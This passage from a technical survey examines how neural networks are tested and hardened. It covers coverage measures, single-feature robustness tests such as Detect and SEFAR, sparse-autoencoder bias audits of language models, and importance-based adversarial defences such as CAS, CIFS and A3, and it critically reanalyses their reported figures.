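Importance-driven coverage rises more for every attack than for random noise, most of which the network classifies correctly. This includes Carlini and Wagner's attack, which leaves the other two measures unchanged. But the increases are only 3 to 5 percentage points, and the measure in the last column is far more sensitive to FGSM and BIM.

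This experiment shows that adversarial images reach new combinations of important neurons. The measure is useful for testing only if the reverse also holds, meaning that test sets with higher coverage contain more failures. The experiment can't establish this, because the added images were already known to be adversarial.

Neuron path coverage, which Xiaofei Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022, extends the idea across layers. It uses relevance to find the chain of important neurons behind each decision, groups similar chains from the training data, and measures how thoroughly a test set covers them.

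Measures like these can also help testers choose which images to label when labelling is expensive and unlabelled images are plentiful. An image raises importance-driven coverage only if it reaches a new combination, so a tester can label one image per combination and skip the rest. With six neurons, a tester would need at most 486 images to match the coverage of any larger test set. However, this also means the measure demands little, because one correctly classified image per combination gives almost no information about how often the network fails on similar images.

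### The dispute over coverage

The case for coverage comes from ordinary software, where a test can't reveal a fault in a line of code that it never runs. In a neural network, almost every input runs almost all of the arithmetic, and failures depend on the exact values. The network in the two-pixel example fails at *p* = 3.7 and succeeds at *p* = 3.5, and both values could easily fall in the same interval. Coverage can therefore be complete while failures remain in every interval.

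Coverage can be useful without guaranteeing anything. A test set that leaves large parts of the feature space untouched is probably missing something, and a coverage measure shows where to look. This is a good reason to use coverage to find gaps, but it doesn't justify treating a high score as evidence that a network is safe.

Several studies have tested the connection directly, mostly for neuron-based measures. Alshareef and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Zenan Li and colleagues that found no correlation between a test set's structural coverage and the number of misclassified natural images in it. They also cite Yizhen Dong and colleagues (2019) and Shenao Yan and colleagues (2020) as finding only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness. In 2020, Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues modified adversarial attacks to increase neuron coverage. The resulting test sets found fewer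 defects, contained images that looked less natural and were more skewed towards particular classes.

Li and colleagues suggested that the failures earlier studies attributed to higher coverage may instead have come from searching for adversarial images, which tools often do to increase coverage. The Fashion-MNIST runs fit this explanation, since those that found the most adversarial inputs covered nothing new.

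The Liverpool group and Gerasimou and colleagues present their measures as an answer to this criticism, because features and important neurons are closer to the network's decisions than neurons in general. That could well make a difference, but neither group repeated the critics' test. Repeating it would mean drawing many test sets of the same size from ordinary images, measuring the coverage of each, and checking whether the sets with higher coverage contain more errors. The sets must be the same size because adding images can only increase the number of intervals or combinations reached, and usually increases the number of errors too.

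The same questions would arise for language models if testers counted sparse-autoencoder units instead of intervals. The Pythia-70M autoencoder has 32,768 units, with 16 active at each position, so a text would need at least 2,048 positions to activate every unit once. The real number would be far higher because some units are rarely active. Testers could weight the units by their measured effect on the output to decide which of the units not yet activated to look for first. But activating a unit once would show only that the test set contains an example of what the unit responds to. Testers would still have to check whether the model handles such examples correctly.

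## Testing robustness by changing one feature at a time

A tester needs a standard for the right answer, because a test can put a network into a new internal condition without showing that it responded correctly. The standard can be simple when the test changes only one feature. If that feature should not matter for the task, the output should stay the same and a large change in the output is a failure, but if the feature should matter, the task may require that change. An importance score can identify the features that affect the output, but someone must still judge which features are relevant to the task.

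### Which features should matter

Under Chen and colleagues' definitions, one pair of inputs with different correct labels is enough to make a feature task-relevant, and one pair with a large enough difference in the logit is enough to make a task-irrelevant feature spurious. A task-irrelevant feature that moves the logit on one face in a million therefore counts as spurious, just like one that moves it on every face, so a tester should report how often the logit moves. A feature can also be task-relevant even though most changes to it don't affect the correct label. For example, a feature might run from no glasses through thin frames to thick ones. It is task-relevant because adding the glasses changes the correct label, but a classifier that stops detecting them as the frames thicken has still failed, so it is safer to judge each change than the feature as a whole.

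Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use a standard that needs no judgement about meaning. In a task with labels *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is any function *f* of the input, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label, and γ-robustly useful if it still does after the worst change δ from a permitted set Δ:

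$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Suppose the labels are equally common and a feature is always 1 or −1 on natural images. If it matches the label on 90% of them, its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the permitted changes can move it by 0.3, its usefulness can fall only to 0.5, so the feature is robustly useful. A second feature that matches on 95% of images has a usefulness of 0.9. But if the permitted changes can move it by 1.2, its usefulness can fall to −0.3, which means an attacker can make it point to the wrong label on average. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness on natural images, so it favours the second feature.

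Robustly useful features can still be irrelevant to the task. For example, water often appears in photographs of ducks, and no tiny change to the pixels removes a lake. A network that passes every test with small pixel changes may therefore still rely on spurious features.

People cannot judge whether a feature is relevant if they cannot see it, and some useful features seem to be invisible to them. Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that a standard network gave each one a chosen wrong label. They then trained a new network on the altered images and wrong labels. The training set looked mislabelled to a person, but the new network classified ordinary test images well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the correct labels of ordinary images.

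Some adversarial examples do not use such patterns. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) took adversarial images designed to fool one network but not copies of it trained from other random seeds. Applying the flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training restored the correct label 86% of the time, compared with 4.5% for images from a standard attack. These failures are specific to one set of trained parameters, and a test built on features that people can name is unlikely to find them.

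### Detect, from a generated face to a verdict

Chen and colleagues turn their definitions into a testing tool called Detect. For a classifier that looks for glasses, it works as follows:

1. Generate a face with StyleGAN and record the classifier's logit.
2. Estimate how sensitive the logit is to each of the generator's 9,088 channels.
3. Keep the 15 most sensitive channels in each coarse or middle layer of the generator and the top 5 in each fine layer.
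4. Shift each of these channels by a fixed amount, in the direction that should reduce the classifier's confidence, and generate a new face.
5. Call the channel influential if the logit falls by more than 40% of its original size.
6. Show a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images) the two faces and a map of their differences, and ask whether the glasses have changed. A majority vote over several faces decides whether the channel is relevant or spurious.
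7. For relevant channels, adjust the shift until the face lies close to the classifier's decision boundary, then ask the vision-language model for the correct label.

The second step can use the gradient, an average of gradients at ten slightly noisy versions of the channel values (SmoothGrad), or a finite difference. To compute the finite difference, the tool raises one channel by a small amount Δ, reruns the generator and classifier, and divides the change in the logit by Δ. This works without access to the classifier's internals but needs a separate run for each channel. On 50 faces, it took 140 seconds per face, compared with about 5.5 for the gradient and 5.8 for SmoothGrad. The channels it selected also lowered confidence less, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.51 for the gradient and 0.58 for SmoothGrad. Over a small enough step, a finite difference should nearly equal the gradient,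 so the step size or rounding errors probably explain the poor result.

A feature can influence the logit enough to pass the 40% threshold without changing the classifier's decision. If the logit is 8 and a shift in the eyebrows lowers it to 4.5, the drop of 3.5 exceeds the threshold of 3.2, but the face is still classified as wearing glasses. The threshold also shrinks with the logit, so for a face with a logit of 0.5 it is only 0.2.

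Chen and colleagues used 88 generated faces to compare two classifiers, a ResNet-50 with all its parameters trained on the task and a vision transformer called SWAG with only its last layers trained. The classifiers' accuracies on glasses were 99.70% and 99.17%, and each had about six influential changes per face. The comparison covers only channels that influenced more than one face.

| | ResNet-50 | SWAG |
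|---|---|---|
| Influential changes | 548 | 524 |
| Left after dropping one-off channels | 415 | 168 |
| Judged relevant | 329 | 55 |
| Judged spurious | 86 | 113 |
| Relevant share of changes | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Relevant share of channels | 0.65 | 0.41 |

Two classifiers with nearly equal accuracy can evidently depend on quite different features. SWAG's spurious features included face width and lighting, while the ResNet's included eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames.

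The exact ratios are less reliable. Dropping one-off channels removed 68% of SWAG's influential changes but only 24% of the ResNet's, so the table covers only a minority of SWAG's influential changes. The paper also lists 39 relevant and 56 spurious channels for SWAG but only 60 channels in total, so many channels presumably received both labels on different faces.

The test also depends on the vision-language model's judgement. Chen and colleagues compared several such models with 69 people who answered 1,069 questions. The models agreed with people less often on which changes were relevant than on an image's correct label. The researchers skipped the relevance step for dog breeds, because judging them takes an expert, and for cars, because the generator draws only cars and no change should stop the detector from finding one.

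The last step finds borderline cases quickly. For the glasses classifier, the search took 1.3 seconds, compared with 97 for Mimicry, an earlier generator, and ended much closer to the decision boundary. But Mimicry got closer to the boundary for the car detector. For the gender classifier, Detect did better when it searched all sensitive channels than when it searched only the relevant ones, perhaps because gender depends on many parts of a face.

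### When one channel changes two things

The rule for spurious features assumes that the test changed only one feature. Suppose a glasses classifier ignores eyebrows, but changing the eyebrow channel also makes the frames slightly fainter. The logit falls because the frames are fainter. A judge who sees that the eyebrows moved and the glasses are intact would call the channel spurious and wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on eyebrows.

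*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) generated 500,000 faces, used classifiers to rate them for attributes such as grey hair and lipstick, and measured how far each channel predicted only one attribute. On this measure of disentanglement, where 1 is perfect, the channel space scored 0.75, against 0.54 for the intermediate space from which the generator computes its channels. The results covered 31 attributes, so a channel could also alter something that nobody measured.

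In a second comparison, which used less natural faces and 25 attributes, the channel space scored 0.63 and an extended version of the intermediate space scored 0.54. Wu and colleagues warn against comparing scores across the two comparisons, but the difference shows that 0.75 is not a fixed property of the generator. The ranking seems more stable, since *Third Time's the Charm?* (2022) also found the channel space to be the most disentangled in the next version of StyleGAN.

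When a channel changes several things at once, Detect calls it relevant if it clearly changes the glasses, and ignores small side effects. This avoids wrongly faulting some classifiers, but it also misses cases where the classifier reacted to the side effect. To check a doubtful case, a tester could copy only the eyebrow region of the altered face into the original and run the classifier again. If the logit returns to its old value, the eyebrows did not cause the change.

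### Starting from a written requirement

*SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a requirement in words. One example, based on Virginia's driving code, is that if a vehicle is in the same lane and within 10 metres ahead, the car will not accelerate. The "if" clause is the precondition and the rest is the postcondition. A domain expert (in the experiments, the researchers) then lists features that should not affect the requirement and arranges them in trees. For example, black, green and blue go below the vehicle's colour.

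The method takes images that satisfy both the precondition and the postcondition and has a diffusion model (an image generator that accepts written instructions) change one feature. The network fails if the precondition still holds but the postcondition does not. A vision-language model describes what changed in the failed images, and the next round tests the most common changes separately. The lists can be left open, and one search added teal, a colour nobody had listed.

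A written requirement makes relevance easier to judge, because a feature's relevance depends on the requirement. For example, changing a truck into a saloon car should not affect the rule about accelerating. But changing a school bus into a saloon car means a rule about stopped school buses no longer applies, so a different response would not be a failure.

Mozumder and colleagues started with 100 images per requirement and edited each one ten times per feature. The driving network had learned from simulated images to predict acceleration and steering. They also tested a network that marks large rocks in photographs of Mars. The next table gives the percentage of edited images that broke each requirement.

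| Requirement | Change | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Don't accelerate towards a close vehicle | Vehicle becomes green | 39.7% |
| | Vehicle becomes blue | 11.3% |
| | Vehicle becomes a truck | 10.5% |
| | Vehicle becomes a green truck | 25.5% |
| Don't steer left from the leftmost lane | Any change of background | 90.3% |
| | Lighting | 29.1% |
| | Traffic-light pole | 26.7% |
| | Lighting and pole together | 51.3% |
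| Detect large rocks on Mars | Dust storm | 2.4% |
| | Strong winds or sun glare | 0% |

These figures can help an engineer decide what to photograph next, which makes them much more useful than a ranking of channels. Their accuracy depends on whether the edited images keep the precondition. Automatic checks found that 93.4% of edited images did, and 91.3% of those in the driving tests. If the other 8.7% of driving images all counted as failures and were spread evenly, they could explain most of the failures for trucks but less than a quarter of those for green vehicles. In the Mars tests, 99.7% of images kept the precondition, so invalid images can't explain the dust-storm failures. When the researchers inspected the worst driving cases by eye, they concluded that the automatic checks had been too strict.

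The 90.3% figure for backgrounds is harder to interpret because the network had been trained only on simulator images, while the diffusion model is designed to produce photorealistic ones. The network may therefore have reacted to the new style as well as the new content. A useful control would be to redraw the backgrounds with the diffusion model, keeping their content the same, and count the failures.

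Mozumder and colleagues report that 16.3% of tests failed on average, but they left out combinations where the broadest edits caused no failures. The average therefore overstates how often the networks fail across all the features considered. Leaving out these combinations can also hide failures that only narrower edits reveal. For Mars, broad weather edits caused no failures because most of them showed strong winds, and the dust-storm failures appeared only when the researchers tested dust storms specifically.

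### What the two approaches miss

Detect can test only the features its generator has learned to vary, and because its tests use generated faces, they don't show how often the classifier fails on photographs of real people. But its users don't have to suspect in advance that a feature such as eyebrows matters. SeFaR can start from images of the real operating environment and needs only the network's outputs, but someone has to think of the broad feature to change. A vision-language model can add teal to a list of colours, but it can't report a cause that it fails to recognise or can't describe.

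Neither approach identifies the latent features of the tested network that produced a failure. Tests of single features can also miss failures that require two changes at once, because features can have a combined effect that neither has alone. For example, the phrase "green hand" means a beginner, but neither word has that meaning by itself. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, measure such interactions with the same kind of sum that Xiong and colleagues used for groups of neurons. For two features, the sum is the output with both present, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither.

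We can use the same sum to check Mozumder and colleagues' claim that combined changes amplify failures. For lighting and the traffic-light pole, it gives 51.3 − 29.1 − 26.7 + 0 = −4.5 percentage points. If the two changes caused failures independently, we would expect a failure rate of 1 − 0.709 × 0.733, or 48%, close to the measured 51.3%. Two separate weaknesses therefore explain the result nearly as well as an interaction does. For green trucks, combining the changes reduced the failure rate from 39.7% for green alone to 25.5%.

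A thorough search for interactions between features soon takes a lot of computation. Twenty features have 190 pairs, so testing each pair on 1,000 images takes 190,000 edits. It would be sensible to test pairs that often occur together in use, such as darkness and rain.

### Removing a feature from the test data

Another kind of test gives every image the same value of a feature and measures how much accuracy the network loses. *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* (2024) does this for a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. The disease shrinks the hippocampus, so its volume ought to matter.

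The method first trains a variational autoencoder, a generator that turns each scan into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the scan from them. It then changes those numbers in small steps, along the gradient of the hippocampus's volume, until the volume in the regenerated scan equals the dataset's average. Limiting the changes to scans the generator can produce keeps them realistic. As a control, the researchers removed ten random features in the same way.

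| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original scans | 0.821 |
| Regenerated, nothing removed | 0.816 |
| Random features removed | 0.816 |
| Brightness removed | 0.806 |
| Aspect ratio removed | 0.798 |
| Volume removed | 0.530 |

Removing the volume reduced the network's performance almost to chance. This is a good result because volume is relevant to the diagnosis, but the same drop for brightness would have been a failure.

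When the researchers edited the pixels directly instead of using the generator, removing volume lowered accuracy only to 0.772, and the results varied more between training runs. So a test that uses unrealistic edits can miss a feature the model depends on, as well as show a dependence that doesn't exist.

Small drops in accuracy are harder to interpret. In an artificial task where two classes of ellipse differed only in aspect ratio, removing the vertical position gave an accuracy of 0.750, compared with 0.786 for random features. The paper concludes that the network did not depend on position. For cell nuclei, removing the hue gave 0.482, compared with 0.524 for random features, and the paper concludes that the network uses hue. The gap for nuclei is only slightly larger, although those results varied less between runs. Setting a threshold in advance would make these conclusions more consistent.

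### Altering features inside language models

A tester can change a sparse-autoencoder unit in a language model directly instead of changing the text. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) searched two Gemma-2 models for units that predicted a patient's race from hospital notes. The most predictive unit in each model responded to mentions of Black patients, and also to words about cocaine and prison.

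They then increased this unit's activation and asked whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing units for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason.

The way the researchers chose the strength of the change may have exaggerated these increases. They tried a range of strengths on 100 other notes and picked one using the share of "yes" answers divided by perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is. Dividing by perplexity guards against garbled text, but rewarding "yes" answers favours strengths that produce the effect being tested.

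Ahsan and Wallace also ran a more realistic test by stating the patient's race in the note and changing nothing else. This produced statistically significant shifts of 0.15 to 0.51 in the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits across five combinations of model and task, with the direction reversed in one case. Setting all the units related to race to zero barely affected the outputs, and in three of the five cases it left the racial gap unchanged. Although increasing their activations can strongly influence the model, these units account for little of its response to race in ordinary notes.

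An audit of mortgage decisions found an even wider gap between altering the text and altering the activations. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model treated the two groups alike. They then computed μ, the average difference between the activations for the two groups, and added it to the activations at one layer:

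$$\tilde h = h + d\,\alpha\,\mu,$$

where *d* is 1 or −1 and sets the direction, and α sets the strength. The flip rate is the share of decisions that change, and they measured it for each layer, strength and direction. At sensitive layers, nearly all decisions flipped in one direction, while the opposite direction had little effect. The asymmetry was reversed in another model, Qwen2.5.

The smallest strength above zero was 5, or five times the average difference between the two groups. Changing a name corresponds to a strength of about 1, and the test with names had found no bias. The flips therefore do not show that the model discriminates on ordinary applications, but they do show that it contains information that could change its decisions under other conditions. Tripathy and Buckmann found that adversarial prompts and a little further training could produce bias, which is a real weakness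 if deliberate misuse is a concern.

The researchers could not trace the difference to particular units with sparse autoencoders. A search limited to units with a racial label could have missed the problem.

Labels can also make a tester misjudge which features are relevant. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted a few words into text that contained no reasoning. This activated 45 to 90% of the units that had looked like reasoning features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A tester who trusted the label would expect such a unit to affect the answer to a mathematics problem, but the unit may only detect words like "therefore".

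Researchers also cannot tell how much a unit matters from how they found it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that changing a unit strongly associated with a behaviour can have a smaller effect than changing a unit with a weaker association, and that the effect is always specific to the edit made.

A better design includes a change that should matter and one that should not. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* does this with 32,000 prompts about grammar. In a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets", making "key" plural requires a different verb, while making "cabinets" singular does not. The researchers use one set of sentence templates and words to choose which units to edit and another to test them, so they don't evaluate an edit on the same data they used to tune it. They also compare the chosen units with random active ones.

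### Reporting a result

The most useful figure for each feature is its flip rate, the share of valid tests in which the decision changed. The tests should start from inputs that the network gets right, so that its existing mistakes are not mixed with those caused by the change. A flip rate means little unless it is reported with the size of the change, evidence that the altered input is realistic, and who judged the feature irrelevant. The tests in this section differ on all of these.

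| Test | Size of change | Check on realism or side effects | Who judged relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Fixed shift of one channel | Shift tuned to avoid visible artefacts | Vision-language model, compared with people |
| Mozumder and colleagues | Described in words | Automatic check of the precondition | Researchers |
| *Measuring Feature Dependency of Neural Networks by Collapsing Feature Dimensions* | Feature set to its average | Accuracy on regenerated images | Medical knowledge |
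| Ahsan and Wallace | Multiple of the highest activation | Perplexity | Researchers |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | 5 to 40 times the average difference | Differences within one racial group | Researchers |

Flip rates for two features are comparable only if the changes are of similar size. A small shift in lighting and a complete change of vehicle differ greatly in size, so it helps to report the flip rate at several strengths. For language models, size can be measured as the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities before and after the change. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) predicted this divergence for 303 single-unit ablations in Pythia-410M, using the local shape of the output distribution. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured values, compared with 0.896 for the units' activations. A tester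 could use such predictions to choose edits that change the model's output by similar amounts, although this experiment covered only one layer and one autoencoder.

A large number of tests can also make results look more precise than they are. Mozumder and colleagues made 1,000 images per feature from 100 originals, with ten edits of each. If the 1,000 results were independent, the 39.7% for green vehicles would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If all ten edits of an original tended to pass or fail together, the margin would be nearly 10 points. Reporting how many originals failed at least once would help readers judge which case is closer.

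Researchers should record their relevance judgements because reasonable people can disagree about them. For example, some diseases are more common in some racial groups, so ignoring race would be wrong for some medical questions. Ahsan and Wallace therefore chose tasks where the patient's own notes should settle the answer. If two people judge the features separately, the report can state how often they agreed and leave disputed features out of the main result.

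### Counting the same flips twice

After measuring a flip rate for each feature, a tester may want a single robustness figure, and weighting the features by importance seems natural. This goes wrong if the importance score is itself a flip rate, like the prediction-based weights in Alshareef's thesis. Let $r_f$ be the flip rate of task-irrelevant feature *f*, and let its weight be its share of all the flips, $w_f = r_f / \sum_g r_g$. The weighted failure rate is then

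$$\sum_f w_f\,r_f = \frac{\sum_f r_f^2}{\sum_f r_f}.$$

The weighted figure uses each flip rate twice, as the value being averaged and as its weight. With two features whose flip rates are 0.4 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.25 and the weighted figure is 0.17/0.5 = 0.34. If an engineer then reduces the second feature's flip rate to 0, the plain average improves to 0.20, but the weighted figure worsens to 0.16/0.4 = 0.40. In general, slightly reducing any flip rate that is below half the weighted figure makes the weighted figure look worse.

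Gradient scores can cause a milder version of the same problem, because shifting features with large gradients tends to flip more decisions. Testers can use either kind of score to decide which features to test first, as long as they don't report the average over those features as the average over all features.

The weights in a robustness figure should instead come from outside the network, for example from how often a feature takes a given value in use and how much harm a failure would do. If the vehicle ahead is a truck 20% of the time and green 2% of the time, then at the failure rates from the driving tests, trucks would cause failures in 0.20 × 10.5% = 2.1% of encounters and green vehicles in 0.02 × 39.7% = 0.8%. Trucks would be the more urgent problem despite their much lower flip rate.

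## Using importance scores in training

If a score shows that a network depends on a feature it shouldn't use, engineers can penalise the feature during training, make it take the same value on clean and attacked images, multiply it by a factor based on its score, or remove it. Most of this work is meant to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, and the gains have been small or have shrunk under stronger tests. Removing features has worked better against spurious correlations, where a person can judge which features are irrelevant.

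In the table, *L* is the ordinary classification loss, λ sets the strength of a penalty and $h_i$ is the value of feature *i*.

| Option | Loss or update | Data needed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress | $L + \lambda \sum_i \text{score}_i$ | Training images, usually with attacked copies | A lower score means less harm |
| Align | *L* + λ × distance between clean and attacked features | Clean and attacked images | Features that move under attack cause the errors |
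| Reweight | $h_i \leftarrow m_i h_i$, with $m_i$ based on the score | Labelled training images | The score is still right on an attacked image |
| Remove | $h_i \leftarrow 0$ | Enough data to compute the score, or a person's judgement | No other feature takes over |

The standard of comparison is plain adversarial training, which uses no importance score. For each training image *x* with label *y*, it searches for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the loss on the changed image:

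$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big].$$

PGD usually does the search. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit is a change of 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel.

### Suppressing and pruning vulnerable features

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression*, define a feature's vulnerability as the average distance between its value on a clean image and its value on the attacked copy $\tilde x$:

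$$v_k = \mathbb{E}\,\lvert h_k(x) - h_k(\tilde x)\rvert.$$

They average this over the features in each layer and then over the layers to get a figure *V* for the whole network, and add λ*V* to the training loss. They also learn a mask that switches features off, training it to lower the loss on attacked images, with a further term that favours keeping fewer features. Despite the method's name, the mask does not depend directly on $v_k$.

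The table gives percentage accuracies for a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10. The paper gives two vulnerability figures for the full method.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 13.8 | 0.077 |
| Ordinary, with pruning | 92.9 | 14.3 | 0.037 |
| Adversarial | 87.5 | 49.9 | 0.050 |
| Adversarial, with penalty | 87.4 | 51.5 | 0.024 |
| Adversarial, with learned mask | 88.4 | 55.6 | 0.022 |
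| Adversarial, with both | 88.2 | 56.2 | 0.016–0.019 |

The full method raises accuracy under attack by more than 6 percentage points, loses no accuracy on clean images and switches off about three quarters of the units. But reducing the vulnerability score explains little of this gain. The penalty halves vulnerability and adds less than 2 points, while the mask lowers vulnerability to about the same level and adds nearly 6. PGD also fools the pruned ordinary network on most images, even though that network is less vulnerable than the adversarially trained one by this measure.

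One reason is that the score depends on the scale of the activations. In the two-pixel network, moving from the image (0, 1) to its adversarial version changes *p* by 0.7, *q* by 0 and *r* by 1.3, an average of 0.67. If we divide the parameters leading into these neurons by ten and multiply those leading out by ten, the average falls to 0.067, but the logits stay the same, so the network still makes the same mistake. A penalty on large parameters discourages this rescaling, but the example shows that a network with a lower score is not necessarily more robust.

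Madaan and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps without reducing the gain, but more steps of one attack can't replace testing with a different attack. AutoAttack, the stronger standard test, combines four attacks, including one that needs no gradients. *Adversarial Pruning* (2024) surveys 26 methods that prune networks while trying to keep them robust. It found that the original papers tested only nine of these methods with AutoAttack, and it warns that weak tests overstate robustness. The survey doesn't include Madaan and colleagues' method, so it doesn't show how much of their gain would remain under AutoAttack.

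### Aligning clean and attacked features

The vulnerability penalty compares each image with its own attacked copy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust feature learning for adversarial defense via hierarchical feature alignment*, instead compare the whole distribution of clean features with the whole distribution of attacked ones, layer by layer. Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one would have to move the values in one set to turn it into the other. A loss of this kind has the form

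$$L + \lambda \sum_l W(P_l, \tilde P_l),$$

where $P_l$ and $\tilde P_l$ are the distributions of clean and attacked features in layer *l*. They report a significant improvement over earlier defences on four datasets, against attackers who know the network's parameters.

Matching distributions does not guarantee that each image keeps its own features. Suppose a feature is 0 on a cat and 1 on a dog, and an attack swaps the two values. The clean and attacked sets each contain one 0 and one 1, so the Wasserstein distance between them is zero, even though the feature has changed by 1 on each image. The alignment term does not penalize this error, so the classification loss on attacked images has to.

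Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, developed a closely related method. They also measure accuracy over a wide range of attack strengths and report the area under the curve, to avoid overrating a defence that works only at the attack strength used in training.

A more recent approach, *DeepDefense* (2025), aligns features with gradients by penalising a layer when the gradient of the loss points in a different direction from the layer's activations. If the activations are (3, 4) and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8), they are aligned, and a small change of (0.4, −0.3), at right angles to both, leaves the loss unchanged to first order. The layer is still exposed to changes along the direction of the activations, such as scaling them all up.

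The paper reports up to 15.2% higher accuracy than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under APGD, an improved version of PGD. That would be a very large gain, but APGD relies on gradients. A penalty that reshapes gradients could weaken the attack without making the network more robust, so attacks that don't use gradients are the more important test.

### Reweighting channels

Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, noticed that adversarial images activate many channels that clean images of the same class rarely do. Their method, CAS, tries to turn these channels down. It attaches a small auxiliary classifier to a late layer, which predicts the label from each channel's average activation. The importance of channel *i* for class *c* is the trained parameter $M_{ic}$ that connects them, and the network multiplies the channel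 by it:

$$h_i \leftarrow M_{ic}\,h_i.$$

During training, *c* is the true label, but in use it is the label the auxiliary classifier predicts. The total loss is the network's classification loss plus a constant β times the auxiliary classifier's classification loss.

On CIFAR-10, CAS raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 84.3% to 86.8% and its accuracy under PGD from 46.5% to 48.9%. Under N-Attack, which can only query the network, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 83.3%. N-Attack had been slightly stronger than PGD on the unmodified network, so its near-total failure with CAS suggests that the module obscured information that the attack needs.

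Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, found that the CAS network's robustness depended on which output the attack targeted. When they aimed PGD only at the network's final output, its accuracy was 88.5%, higher than its 86.7% on clean images. When they aimed the attack at the auxiliary classifier, accuracy fell to 45.3%, below the 46.6% of plain adversarial training. This is probably because the true label chooses the multipliers during training, so later layers can learn to predict the label from the pattern of multipliers. An attacker then only has to fool the auxiliary classifier. An attack on the final output gets no gradient to help it do so, because choosing a label is an all-or-nothing step.

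Yan and colleagues' own method, CIFS, uses a gradient score. A small probe network makes a provisional prediction. The relevance $g_i$ of channel $i$ is the gradient of the sum of that prediction's two largest logits with respect to a uniform shift in the channel. The multipliers $m_i$ are the softmax of these relevances, so the most relevant channels get the largest multipliers.

Using the top two logits matters because the true class often has the second-highest logit on an attacked image. With only the top logit, fooling the probe was enough to fool the network.

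Compared with plain adversarial training, CIFS raised accuracy under 100-step PGD from 44.7% to 48.7% at the end of training and lowered clean accuracy from 84.6% to 83.9%. But plain adversarial training overfits, and it had reached 49.5% earlier, close to the 49.8% that CIFS reached at its best. On a larger network, plain adversarial training reached 54.2% at its best and CIFS reached 52.0%. Stopping plain adversarial training early therefore gives the same benefit without an importance score. Adding CIFS to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 43.7%.

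### A common test, and better data

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) compares these modules on the same ResNet-18 design, using CIFAR-10. FSR, from 2023, tries to correct non-robust features instead of discarding them. A3 is the paper's own method.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
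| Plain adversarial | 85.04 | 47.51 | 44.28 |
| With CAS | 82.45 | 48.93 | 43.40 |
| With CIFS | 80.62 | 49.45 | 43.65 |
| With FSR | 82.78 | 50.05 | 45.92 |
| With A3 | 84.37 | 57.01 | 47.28 |

CAS and CIFS both help against PGD but do worse than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack. Their original papers reported gains under AutoAttack, from 41.90% to 44.74% for CAS and from 44.00% to 46.20% for CIFS. Yan and colleagues had already measured CAS at 42.70%, below their baseline of 44.00%. They used only 2,000 images, so each of their figures has a standard error of about 1 point, but two separate groups have now found that CAS doesn't help under AutoAttack. The evidence against CIFS is weaker, since it comes from one comparison, with a difference of 0.6 points.

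A3 learns which channels to turn down instead of taking a score from a separate classifier. It predicts a mask over the channels, adds up the activation magnitudes inside the mask ($s_2$) and in the whole layer ($s_1$), and computes

$$f = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}.$$

Channels inside the mask are multiplied by 1 − *f* and the others by *f*. If $s_1$ is 100 and $s_2$ is 50, *f* is 0.85, so the selected channels keep 15% of their activation and the rest keep 85%. During training, the module also makes an amplified version by reversing the sign of the adjustment. One added loss term penalises the network if the turned-down version has a higher classification loss than the amplified version. Another pulls the turned-down version's logits on clean and attacked images towards each other and away from the amplified version's logits.

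A3 gains 9.5 points under PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack, so PGD, the weaker test, overstates the benefit about threefold. The 3-point gain may well be real, and A3 lowers clean accuracy by only 0.7 points, or 1.8 on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset. But CAS and CIFS also looked good in the papers that introduced them, so A3 needs the same outside scrutiny.

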